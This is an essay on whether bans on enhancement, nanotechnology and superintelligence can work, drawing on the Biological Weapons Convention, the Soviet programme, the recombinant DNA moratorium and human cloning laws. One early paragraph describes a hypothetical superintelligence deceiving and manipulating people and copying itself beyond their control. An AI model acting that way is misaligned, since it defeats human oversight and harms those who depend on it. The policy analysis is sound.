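# Banning human enhancement, nanotechnology and AI: the arguments and the record of past bans

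## What a technology ban forbids and what it is meant to prevent

Some people want to ban human enhancement, advanced nanotechnology or advanced artificial intelligence because they fear two outcomes. In the transhumanist outcome, people alter themselves so much that they differ in kind from present humans. In the machine outcome, AI systems replace humans or take control from them. The usual objection to a ban is that some government, company or determined individual will develop the technology anyway. The strength of this objection depends a good deal on which technology is banned.

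Genetic engineering bears mostly on the transhumanist outcome. Human enhancement means changing a person's body, brain or genes to exceed normal health rather than to restore it, and a genetic change in an embryo, egg or sperm passes to descendants. Enough such changes over enough generations could split humanity into separate kinds. (The same laboratory skills could produce an engineered plague, which is a different danger but tends to come up in the same debates.)

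The feared device in nanotechnology is the molecular assembler, a hypothetical machine that would build objects, possibly including copies of itself, by placing molecules one by one. An assembler that copied itself and escaped might spread like a germ and use up living things as raw material. That disaster fits neither outcome neatly, since nobody and nothing would be in charge afterwards. Nanotechnology could also contribute to the transhumanist outcome. In *Against Unrestricted Human Enhancement*, the philosophers Lin and Allhoff (2008) imagine computers small enough to sit inside the body and speed up thinking, until person and machine become hard to tell apart.

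The machine outcome depends mainly on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) describe how people could lose control of such a system if it deceived and manipulated them, or copied and improved itself until they could no longer intervene. It might then pursue goals that large parts of humanity would find deeply undesirable.

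Not everyone fears both futures. The Extropy Institute was a transhumanist organisation, and its *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) recommends that humans absorb advances in computing into their own bodies and institutions, so that they never face a separate race of machines. On that view, the transhumanist outcome would prevent the machine outcome, so a ban on both would remove that protection.

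### Four things a ban can forbid

A ban here is a rule that forbids an activity indefinitely and penalizes violations. It can cover a use, a product, a line of research or the supply of an input.

Steroids in sport are the standard example of a banned use. Sports bodies forbid athletes to take them, but doctors still prescribe them and laboratories still study them. The technologist Ramez Naam had argued that nobody can stop research into enhancement without also stopping research into healing. Lin and Allhoff cite steroids to reply that opponents of enhancement can forbid its use and leave the research alone.

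A product ban forbids making the product for any purpose. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced one such ban, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. According to the announcement, reproduced in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), the act would outlaw AI systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance and punish violators with 20 years in prison.

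Research bans apply before any product exists. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require members to restrict research that contributes to the most advanced AI and research that could undermine the methods for checking compliance.

An input ban restricts something the activity requires. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to make, so governments can control the bomb by controlling the material. Proposed limits on computing power for AI take the same approach.

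Whether an input ban can work depends on how scarce the input is. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A government might first ban the research, but it would have to close physics departments without explaining why, and the dismissed students would speculate until some of them worked out the secret. It might then ban the materials, but it would have to confiscate window panes. Bostrom expects that neither policy would hold for long. For the same reason, he would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because a cheaper method would weaken the barrier that the scarce material now provides.

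A moratorium, unlike a ban, is meant to end, either on a date or when stated conditions are met. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a "prohibition", but it is a moratorium because the prohibition would lapse once scientists broadly agreed that the work was safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests more concrete conditions, such as a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in aligning AI with human intentions. The Sanders bill combines a ban with a moratorium. It would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules are in place, according to Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Marcus, a cognitive scientist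 and frequent critic of the AI industry, could accept a temporary pause, even one of several years, but opposes the bill because he reads it as a permanent ban by one country acting alone.

Licensing forbids an activity only to people without permission. Bostrom suggests that DNA could be made to order by a few closely watched companies, instead of on synthesis machines that anybody can buy. A licence leaves a legal route open, so people are less tempted to use an illegal one. Licensing also keeps the equipment and skills in use.

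### The circumvention argument

The circumvention argument is the claim that a ban fails because someone able and willing will do the forbidden thing elsewhere, in secret or under another name. Its defenders rarely lay out the steps. They run roughly as follows:

1. The technology offers large benefits, such as health, wealth or military strength, to whoever develops it.
2. Many actors can develop it or soon will, and at least one of them will want the benefits enough to ignore the ban.
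3. No authority can find and stop every such actor.
4. So someone will develop it in spite of the ban.
5. Once someone has, the harm that the ban's authors feared will follow.
6. So the ban fails, and those who obeyed it have given up the benefits for nothing.

The Extropy Institute essay doubts that anyone could enforce a ban on every company, government and hidden group. It notes that the world failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons even though they are frightening and comparatively easy to detect. It also warns that a ban obeyed only by the responsible would disarm them and leave the technology to people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". For enhancement, the harm from a failed ban looks more like that of drug prohibition. *Risks of Prohibition*, a post on Naam's website, predicts a black market with higher prices and worse safety. Miah (2009), in *Human Enhancement*,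 endorses a similar argument by the legal scholar Maxwell Mehlman that bans on enhancement would be ineffective and would probably do more harm than good.

People who want to get round a ban have four main routes.

Patients already travel abroad for surgery that their own country denies them or that costs too much at home, and Lin and Allhoff accept that wealthy people would do the same for enhancements. They see this as an argument for worldwide restrictions, though they concede that these are probably unachievable.

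A government can sign a ban on a technology and then develop it in secret. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists covert state projects within member countries, along with countries that never join, as threats to its own scheme. Verification, in which parties to a ban check that the others obey it, is meant to prevent such secret projects.

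Someone who wants a forbidden enhancement can call it a treatment. Naam held that scientists cannot draw a clear line between the two. Lin and Allhoff answer that a distinction can be real without a sharp boundary, just as heaps of sand exist even though removing a single grain never turns a heap into something less. That is a good philosophical answer, but it is weaker in court, where a prosecutor has to say which side of the line a given procedure falls on. AI raises the same problem. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a study of legal personality for machines, doubts that a law could define "likeness to a human mind" in computational terms, and warns that prohibition may drive the work underground or offshore.

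Once the first developer has done the hard part, others can copy the result. Spies in the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union build its first atomic bomb, although Bostrom cites the judgment that Soviet scientists would have built one within another year or two without them. In the late 1970s, the staff of a magazine, *The Progressive*, pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published their account. Perhaps four governments knew the mechanism at the time, and all of them kept it secret.

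Steps 1 to 4 are true of almost any law. Lin and Allhoff point out that people still murder and speed, but nobody concludes that the laws against either should be repealed. The argument therefore depends on step 5, whether a few violations are enough to cause the harm.

Step 2 is also open to dispute when the actors are rival states. Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence say that both states will race because each gains by continuing whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues tested this with a game in which two states each choose to race or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that strikes both. If a state fears losing the race more than it fears the catastrophe, racing is the only stable result, especially when the two are close. If both states consider the catastrophe bad enough, each does best to pause whatever the other does. In intermediate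 cases, either each state will pause only if it trusts the other to do so, or the leader pauses while the laggard takes the chance to race. Roussel and colleagues think a stable moratorium is possible only under a narrow range of conditions at present, but that this range is growing as fear of losing control spreads. The two players represent the few states with enough computing hardware and talent to compete, so the result doesn't apply to a technology that thousands of small groups could develop.

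### How long a ban holds

A simple model shows how much the number of actors matters. Call one completed act of the forbidden kind a breach. Suppose that N actors could commit one, and that each does so with probability p in any given year. A single actor gets through a year without a breach with probability 1 − p. For the ban to hold for T years, that has to happen N × T times in a row, so the chance that it holds is

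(1 − p)^(NT).

The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation survives when many of its members have the means to destroy it. For a ban lasting ten years, three cases come out as follows:

| Actors (N) | Yearly probability for each (p) | Chance that the ban holds for ten years |
|---|---|---|
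| 10 | 1% | about 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | about 37% |
| 10 | 0.1% | about 90% |

These numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured p for any of these technologies. The first two rows agree because the result depends almost entirely on the expected number of breaches, N × p × T, which is 1 in both. If a technology spreads to a hundred times as many people, each of them must be a hundred times less likely to misuse it for the risk to stay the same. Controlling a scarce input lowers N, while penalties and inspections lower p.

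For biotechnology, N could be very large. As a rough proxy, Sotos counted the people who had published five or more papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and found about 180,000. With that many actors, a ban has an even chance of lasting ten years only if each actor's chance of breaking it in a given year is about one in 2.6 million. The count overstates the number of capable actors, since many people who can write such a paper could not make and deliver a weapon.

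The model also assumes that the actors decide independently and that N and p stay fixed. Neither assumption is realistic. Suppose nobody knows how tempting a technology will turn out to be, and p is equally likely to be zero for all ten actors or 2% for all of them. The average is still 1%, but the chance of ten years without incident rises from 37% to about 57%, because the actors' choices are now correlated. Growth in N has the opposite effect. In one of Sotos' examples, the median survival time falls from 600 years to about 190 when the number of actors grows by 1% a year.

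People may take a harmful step by mistake as well as out of malice. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers actors who all want the common good but can misjudge whether a step is beneficial. If the step is in fact harmful and each of N actors has probability p of judging it beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In the paper's example, where the harm is as large as the typical error in judgment, that chance is about one half with four actors. A ban aimed at malicious actors therefore also has to restrain well-meaning people who overestimate the benefits, and there may be many more of them.

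### When one breach is enough

The chance that a ban is never broken is the right figure to use only when a single breach is enough to cause the harm. One escaped replicator or uncontrolled superintelligence might change the whole world, while one cloned child changes little for anyone outside the family.

Bostrom compares two imagined technologies. With the first, five semi-skilled people working for a year could build one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons. Terrorists would become more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. With the second, the same group could, in the same time, make a germ that kills billions from a single release. He expects that this technology would probably destroy civilisation within a few years, even though it is no easier to use than the first. The more destructive a single incident is, the harder the technology can be to use and still endanger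 the world.

When harm builds up over many breaches, a ban should be judged by how many breaches it prevents. Suppose a law cut the number of genetically enhanced children in a generation from a million to a thousand. The law would have been broken a thousand times, but the population would remain almost entirely as it was. Laws against human cloning guard against acts of this sort, and a few violations would not show that such laws are useless. However, the first breaches can encourage more. Lin and Allhoff ask whether parents would feel pressure to enhance their children once other parents had done so. If they did, violations could multiply until the ban had little effect.

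When a single breach could cause the harm, the reason to want a ban is strongest, but the ban is also hardest to enforce, because p has to be close to zero for every capable actor, including people whom no punishment deters. Bostrom follows this reasoning to a world in which everyone wears a camera and microphone that software monitors around the clock, which he estimates would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output. He offers it as a picture of what full protection might require, and mostly leaves its dangers aside. The Extropy Institute essay treats coercive enforcement as reason enough to reject the whole approach. How much surveillance a ban needs depends on N. If only a few companies and states can build superintelligence, inspectors can watch those few, but if anyone with ordinary equipment can build it, the choice is closer to Bostrom's, between constant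 surveillance of everyone and incomplete protection.

A ban that will eventually fail can still be worth having for the delay. In the model, the first breach comes after about 1/(Np) years on average, or ten years in the first two cases of the table and a hundred in the third. Bostrom argues that even if every possible technology will eventually be developed, the order matters, because a vaccine or a detector does the most good when it comes before the weapon. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, applied similar reasoning to superintelligence in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers believe that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until 2040, through a slowdown that the United States and China would verify, and use the time to prepare.

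People can also die because a technology is delayed. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since people now alive will die of age and disease, and a superintelligence might save them. If only their interests count, he finds, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), he recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. A long ban looks better to someone who also counts future generations, provided that people use the extra time to make the technology safer and that the ban slows reckless developers at least as much as careful ones.

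## Biological weapons, gene splicing and the first case against suppression, 1969 to 1986

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which use living germs to cause disease or death. The decision came out of the government's first review of its chemical and biological weapons in more than 15 years, according to Nixon's *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969). Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, had asked for the review. He also wanted officials to stop using the label "CBW" because it lumped chemical warfare together with biological research, according to document summaries in the U.S. Department of State's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Once officials treated the two separately, the government could give up biological weapons while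 keeping chemical ones.

Nixon confined the biological programme to defensive research, and in February 1970 the government also renounced toxins, which are poisons produced by living things. It destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities, some of them into cancer laboratories. The United States took these steps unilaterally. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (Goldblat, 1997) notes that it decided to destroy its stockpile whether or not a treaty followed.

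Under the Geneva Protocol of 1925, states had promised not to use biological weapons but could still make and store them. Britain now proposed to ban possession as well, and to leave chemical weapons for later. The Soviet Union opposed separating the two until 1971, then negotiated the final wording with the United States. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that this wording dropped the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It was the first treaty to abolish a whole category of weapons. The computer scientist Bill Joy later cited the weapons treaties as a model for giving up other technologies.

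Members of the convention may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs or toxins, except in types and quantities they can justify for medical, protective or other peaceful purposes. They also may not build weapons to deliver them or help anyone else get them. Whether a flask of bacteria is legal therefore depends on what its owner intends to do with it. The treaty sets no standard for how much of a germ or toxin a country may need for peaceful work. Members had nine months to destroy their weapons or turn them to peaceful use, but they did not have to declare what they had or prove they had destroyed it.

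The Soviet Union would not consider on-site inspection before 1986, according to *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (2019). American officials expected this, and Cross (2021) reports that the US negotiator called the convention a "gentleman's agreement". Inspections would have been hard to design anyway. Inspectors at a nuclear plant can add up the material that enters and leaves, but that does not work for germs, which multiply. Goldblat adds that a few people can produce dangerous quantities in places that are hard to identify, and that defensive work can look the same as offensive work at certain stages.

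A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, but it must bring evidence that few countries can collect, and any permanent member of the Council, as the Soviet Union was, can veto action. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, does provide for inspections at short notice. Members of the biological convention agreed in 1994 to negotiate stronger measures, but those talks ended in 2001 without an inspection system. Dando and Whitby (2025), who had worked on that effort from outside government, still described the task as one for the coming years.

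### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that formally look after a treaty, and it violated the convention from the day it took effect. It had worked on biological weapons since 1928. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion. The new programme was meant to use genetic engineering to produce germs better suited to war than natural ones.

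By Leitenberg's count, the programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly lists five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants. Many were civilian in name and belonged to the health and agriculture ministries or to Biopreparat, which was presented as a pharmaceutical enterprise. At least seven or eight were reserve factories, which together could have started producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. The programme had got less far with genetic engineering than its founders hoped, and in 1990 its stockpiles still held only unmodified strains. Its delivery systems could not reach the United States outside Alaska.

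Western governments learned the scale of the programme from a defector. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the main facilities, fled to Britain in October 1989, more than 14 years after the convention took effect. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. A second senior scientist, Ken Alibek, defected in 1992 and supplied more detail.

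Exposure did not end the programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close it. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but left the military officials responsible for it in their posts. Russia then agreed to open its military facilities to visits, but its negotiators stalled until the talks stopped in 1996. Western aid helped convert the civilian sites, and visitors could confirm that these had turned to legitimate work. But three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014, and nobody outside Russia could say whether or when the programme had ended.

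The Soviet leadership's reasons for doing this are harder to establish because the papers on the original decision are still secret. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) relies largely on interviews with former Biopreparat scientists. Most of them said that Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, played the leading role. Soviet biology lagged well behind the West's, and Ovchinnikov seems to have concluded that only a military programme would attract the money to catch up. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would not fund ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support."

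Distrust of the Americans also played a part. At compulsory briefings, the KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons. Soviet officials toured the former American facilities in August 1972, but the head of the delegation complained that the visit was superficial. For more than a year after Nixon's announcement, American agencies had also used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that a covert American programme continued. Leitenberg calls this "incomprehensibly foolish", but concludes from interviews with former Soviet officials that the deception did not influence the decision.

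The Soviet case supports much of the circumvention argument. A capable state wanted the weapons enough to ignore the ban, and no authority found the programme in time to stop it. Dozens of sites went unnoticed because each could pass for an ordinary medical or agricultural institute. It was mainly people who had worked inside the programme who revealed it, which is worrying because a smaller programme would have had fewer people to defect. Even after discovering the breach, Britain and the United States had little means of forcing a nuclear-armed state to comply.

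The Soviet Union breached the ban, but the United States did give up its biological weapons, and 140 states had joined the convention by 1997. Some of those states might otherwise have built such weapons. Nobody knows how many, and the Soviet breach doesn't help us estimate the number, so it doesn't show that the ban achieved nothing.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

While the Soviet Union was building up its programme, biologists in the West voluntarily halted a small part of the same science. In the early 1970s they had learned to join DNA from different organisms, forming recombinant DNA, and grow it in bacteria. Some of them worried that a laboratory might accidentally create a germ that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics.

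In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to discuss the hazards. The group's open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), appeared in *Science* that July with eleven signatures. It asked researchers to put off two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the risks. Time's *DOOMSDAY* says that one type involved animal tumour viruses and the other would have made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Other genetic research could continue.

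The moratorium lasted about seven months. Many scientists protested, but it was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Several things probably helped. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the basic method and were giving up experiments of their own. Few laboratories could do the work yet. The request was narrow, and an international conference was due to review it, so complying meant only a delay. Academic biologists also gain little from an experiment without publishing it, and publishing would have exposed the breach. Secret weapons laboratories don't need to publish. "Universally observed" can only describe open science, since nobody outside the Soviet Union could check what its military biologists were doing in 1974.

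The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, California, with about 150 scientists and some lawyers. It replaced the moratorium with graded precautions. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside them, and researchers would still postpone the most dangerous work. The participants had a good deal to lose from a longer halt. Nobody had yet put the technique to practical use, but the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) predicted that it would transform molecular biology and have significant practical value.

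In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into detailed rules for the research it funded. It began to relax them in 1979, after several years of experiments without the accidents people had feared. By the early 1980s, most recombinant DNA work needed only ordinary laboratory precautions.

### Drexler's argument

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), published three years before Pasechnik defected, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that trying to suppress a dangerous technology could be worse than useless. He was concerned with molecular assemblers and advanced AI. Drexler assumed that someone would build an assembler, though scientists have since disputed whether anyone could. He did not want these technologies left unchecked, because he feared what advanced AI could lead to and thought that escaped replicators could destroy the living world in days.

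The chapter "Strategies and Survival" goes through the ways in which people might try to stop the research. For nanotechnology, its argument runs as follows:

1. Nanotechnology grows out of ordinary biochemistry in small steps, and each step brings medical, military or economic benefits. There is no natural place to stop, and somebody always has a reason to continue.
2. A scientist who refuses to do the work does not prevent it, because others will do it.
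3. A popular movement can win a ban only where the people hold power, which means in the democracies.
4. If the democracies stop, a more repressive state will take the lead.
5. That state could use assemblers to conquer or exterminate other nations. Nuclear weapons can destroy a country but cannot occupy or govern it, so people can still resist a nuclear power. They could not resist a state with assemblers.
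6. A ban in the democracies alone would therefore be worse than no ban.
7. A worldwide ban would avoid this danger, but nobody could verify it. Nuclear weapons require rare isotopes and large installations, while dangerous replicators would be microscopic and might come from any hidden laboratory.
8. One power might try to impose a ban by force. It would have to conquer rivals that have nuclear weapons, refrain from developing the technology itself, and keep watch over the whole world forever.
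9. So suppression will fail, and if it partly succeeds, it will leave the technology to the least scrupulous.

Drexler thought that only policing "on a totalitarian scale" could prevent independent development indefinitely, and that such policing would be about as dangerous as the technology. He also objected that campaigns for a ban would waste the energy of activists and turn researchers against them. He proposed instead that the democracies stay ahead, keep the first assemblers in sealed laboratories, hide or destroy the records of how they were made, and use the time this gained to build an automated defence. He accepted "selective, intelligently targeted delay" if its purpose was to prepare.

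The Soviet programme, still secret when Drexler wrote, closely fits several of these steps. The Biological Weapons Convention lacked a clear line between permitted and forbidden work, and nobody could verify compliance. After a democracy gave up the weapons, a repressive state built the largest programme in the world. Drexler doubted that the democracies could keep a major breakthrough secret, because too many people would be involved for too many years. The Soviet Union had dozens of facilities, yet it hid the scale of its programme for well over a decade. If closed societies keep secrets better than open ones, an unverified ban favours them, which strengthens his case.

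But the disaster he predicted for the democracies did not follow. Biological weapons gave the Soviet Union no means of ruling other countries, and the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The argument therefore depends mostly on step 5, because one cheating state can ruin everyone who obeyed only if the technology gives its first owner a decisive advantage.

Step 4 also needs a qualification. The United States gave up biological weapons but kept the science, so the Soviet Union took the lead in the weapons while its biology remained behind. *Engines of Creation* is about bans on research, under which a country would have given up both. A country can copy the American approach only if it can separate the weapon from the research, which would be difficult with a machine that is dangerous as soon as someone builds it.

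The recombinant DNA moratorium is limited evidence against step 2. The leading researchers stopped and nobody is known to have carried on without them, but the pause lasted only seven months, when the technique had no commercial product and few people could use it. This was close to the targeted delay that Drexler was willing to accept. It shows that scientists can hold back for long enough to write safety rules, but we can infer little from it about whether they would obey a ban that had no end date or denied them a large reward.

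## Human cloning, 1997 to 2026: the example most often cited

People who argue that somebody will always get round a ban usually cite human cloning. Many countries forbade it after scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep, and within a few years a physicist, two fertility doctors and a religious sect had said they would clone people anyway. As of 2026, nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned child.

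Reproductive cloning aims to produce a child with the same genes as another person, living or dead. Research cloning starts the same way, but scientists take the embryo apart after a few days to obtain stem cells, which can grow into any tissue in the body. Almost every government wanted to forbid reproductive cloning, but disagreement over research cloning prevented a worldwide treaty.

### How cloning works and how often it fails

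The technique that produced Dolly the sheep in 1996 is somatic cell nuclear transfer. In humans it would go as follows:

1. A laboratory takes an egg from a woman and removes the nucleus, which holds nearly all of the egg's DNA.
2. It fuses the emptied egg with a body cell, such as a skin cell, from the person it wants to copy.
3. A jolt of electricity makes the egg start dividing as though a sperm had fertilised it.
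4. Over five or six days the embryo grows into a hollow ball of cells. The outer cells will help form the placenta and the inner ones will form the body.
5. A doctor transfers the embryo to a woman's womb, where it has to implant and survive until birth.

Most cloning attempts fail because the egg doesn't fully reset the body cell's DNA. A skin cell keeps many genes switched off, and the egg has to undo those settings and restore the ones an early embryo needs. A Yale fertility specialist explained in Scientific American's *Doctor attempts to clone people* that so many genes have to change that something is likely to go wrong.

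The researchers who cloned Dolly the sheep fused 277 eggs, of which only 29 grew into embryos fit to transfer and one became a lamb. Greely (2020) puts the failures before Dolly at about 250 in *Human reproductive cloning*. Cloning monkeys took another two decades. A Chinese group led by Qiang Sun and Zhen Liu announced the first two, both cynomolgus monkeys, in January 2018, and then tried the same method on rhesus monkeys.

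The rhesus results were much worse. *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application in monkey somatic cell nuclear transfer* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the cloned embryos implanted less than half as often as embryos from ordinary fertilisation, and that most of the pregnancies failed, typically around day 40. The placentas of cloned monkeys were overgrown and calcified. The group therefore moved the inner cells of cloned embryos into the outer shells of fertilised ones, so that a normal embryo would supply the placenta. One healthy male was born this way and was still alive more than two years later.

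| Animal and year of report | Cloned embryos transferred | Pregnancies | Live births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep (Dolly), 1997 | 29 | 1 | 1 |
| Cynomolgus monkeys, 2018 | about 80 | 6 | 2 |
| Rhesus monkeys, usual method, 2024 | 484 | 22 | 1, which died within a day |
| Rhesus monkeys, new placenta, 2024 | 11 | 2 | 1 |

With the usual cloning method, 1% to 3% of embryos result in live births in most mammals, and 5% to 20% do in cattle. These rates have not improved much with practice. *Factors Influencing the Production Efficiency of Cloned Pigs*, published in January 2026, gives rates between 1.5% and 2.9% for pigs.

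Nobody knows what share of transferred human clone embryos would result in a birth. If it were 2%, a cloner would need to transfer about 35 embryos for an even chance of at least one birth. That would require many more eggs, since most fused eggs never become usable embryos. The 484 rhesus embryos went into 96 surrogate mothers.

### Cloned human embryos, fraudulent and real

For years, cloned human embryos stopped growing after a few divisions. Advanced Cell Technology, a company in Massachusetts, announced the first ones in November 2001. It had put new nuclei into 19 eggs, but only seven began to divide and none got beyond six cells, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning* (2006). Other scientists doubted that these were embryos. An egg contains the molecules it needs for its first few divisions, so it can divide a little even without a working nucleus, as First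 Things' *attempts at reproductive cloning ongoing* (2006) explains.

The company wanted stem cells, as did most scientists in the field. Tissue grown from an embryo cloned from a patient might repair the patient's organs, and the immune system should not reject it. In 2004 Hwang Woo Suk of Seoul National University reported the first stem cells from a cloned human embryo, and in 2005 he reported eleven more sets, all made with cells from patients. His team had made up the results in both papers, as the university's investigators concluded by January 2006.

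Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned monkey embryos in 2007, after using more than 15,000 monkey eggs. In 2013 it did the same with human embryos, partly by adding caffeine to the fluid they grew in. Other laboratories soon repeated the work. Mitalipov did not try to start a human pregnancy.

Hwang and Mitalipov weren't trying to evade a ban on cloned children, but their work shows when evasion became feasible. Before 2013 nobody had shown that a cloned human embryo could live even a week, so anyone who promised a cloned baby was promising something no scientist yet knew how to do.

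### The laws and the failed treaty

The news about Dolly broke in February 1997, and governments began to act within days. On 4 March President Bill Clinton barred federal money for human cloning and asked private laboratories to refrain from it. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for science and culture, denounced the practice in a declaration the same year.

The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, adopted the first binding international ban in 1998. Its protocol forbids any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. Each country decides what counts as a human being, so countries that disagree about embryos can still join. The National Research Council's *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002) counted 19 signatories. Britain and Germany did not sign because they had not signed the convention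 to which the protocol belongs, though both outlawed reproductive cloning in national law.

France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty at the United Nations in 2001. Almost every country agreed that reproductive cloning should be illegal, but the Vatican, which regards an embryo as a human being, asked for a ban on research cloning as well. The United States and Costa Rica led the countries that supported the wider ban. Belgium, Britain and more than two dozen others wanted to ban only reproductive cloning and let each country regulate research cloning.

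Many opponents of all cloning thought the narrower treaty would make things worse rather than serve as a first step. If scientists may clone an embryo but may not transfer it to a womb, they can only freeze it or destroy it, and American critics called such rules "clone-and-kill" laws. Britain told the General Assembly in December 2003 that it would never join a treaty that banned research cloning. Neither group could get what it wanted without the other's consent, and supporters of the research had little reason to hurry. A Danish diplomat told the Center for Public Integrity that "time is on our side", because five more years would bring significant research.

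According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Special report* (2004), the negotiations stalled in November 2003, when a UN committee voted to postpone the matter. Iran and other Islamic states had suggested the delay, and most of them had not yet settled their own policies. Ian Wilmut, who had led the team that cloned Dolly, blamed the United States for wasting the chance to outlaw reproductive cloning everywhere.

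In 2005 the General Assembly settled for a declaration with no legal force. It asked members to outlaw all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. Each side could interpret this wording as it liked. The United States, Germany and Italy were among the 84 countries that voted in favour, while Britain, India and South Korea voted against.

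The same dispute has kept the United States Congress from banning reproductive cloning, though nearly everyone involved wanted to ban it. In July 2001 the House of Representatives voted by 265 to 162 to ban all human cloning, and passed the bill again in 2003, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2007 a bill to ban only reproductive cloning failed in the House by 204 to 213.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, had addressed this gap in 1998 by announcing that anyone who wanted to clone a human being needed its permission, and that it would refuse because of unresolved safety questions. Some legal scholars doubt that Congress gave the agency this power, since a cloned embryo does not seem to be a "drug". According to The New Atlantis' *Part Four*, written around 2015, seven states banned all human cloning, ten banned only reproductive cloning, and more than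 half had no law on the subject. Oregon, where Mitalipov works, had no law.

The number of countries with a ban grew quickly in the 2000s. In 2004, UNESCO counted 21 countries that explicitly banned human cloning and eight more that interpreted older laws as banning it. By 2007 there were more than 50, according to Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences*, and around 2010 the Center for Genetics and Society's *Cellular reprogramming and bans on reproductive cloning* put the figure at "some five dozen". That figure, the latest available, leaves more than a hundred countries without a ban. But Britain, France, Germany, Japan, China, South Korea and Singapore all had one by 2004, so the bans cover much of the world's cloning expertise.

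Some of these laws are, in theory, easy to get round. California's defined cloning as the transfer of a nucleus into a human egg, so using a cow's egg would have been legal. In 2006 one of the would-be cloners published a study of dozens of embryos made from human DNA and cow eggs, though he said he would not put them into women. Canada avoided the problem by forbidding anyone to create a human clone "by using any technique".

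### The people who tried

In 2002 the National Research Council predicted that a voluntary moratorium on human cloning would probably fail. It thought the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA had held partly because the scientists able to do the work agreed with it. Later, most American biologists followed the safety rules because they depended on federal grants. Private fertility clinics had the basic skills for cloning and did not need the grants, and several groups had already announced plans to clone humans.

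In January 1998 Richard Seed, a physicist in Chicago, became one of the first people to declare that he would clone a human being. Members of Congress responded with several bills, but Seed seems to have done nothing further.

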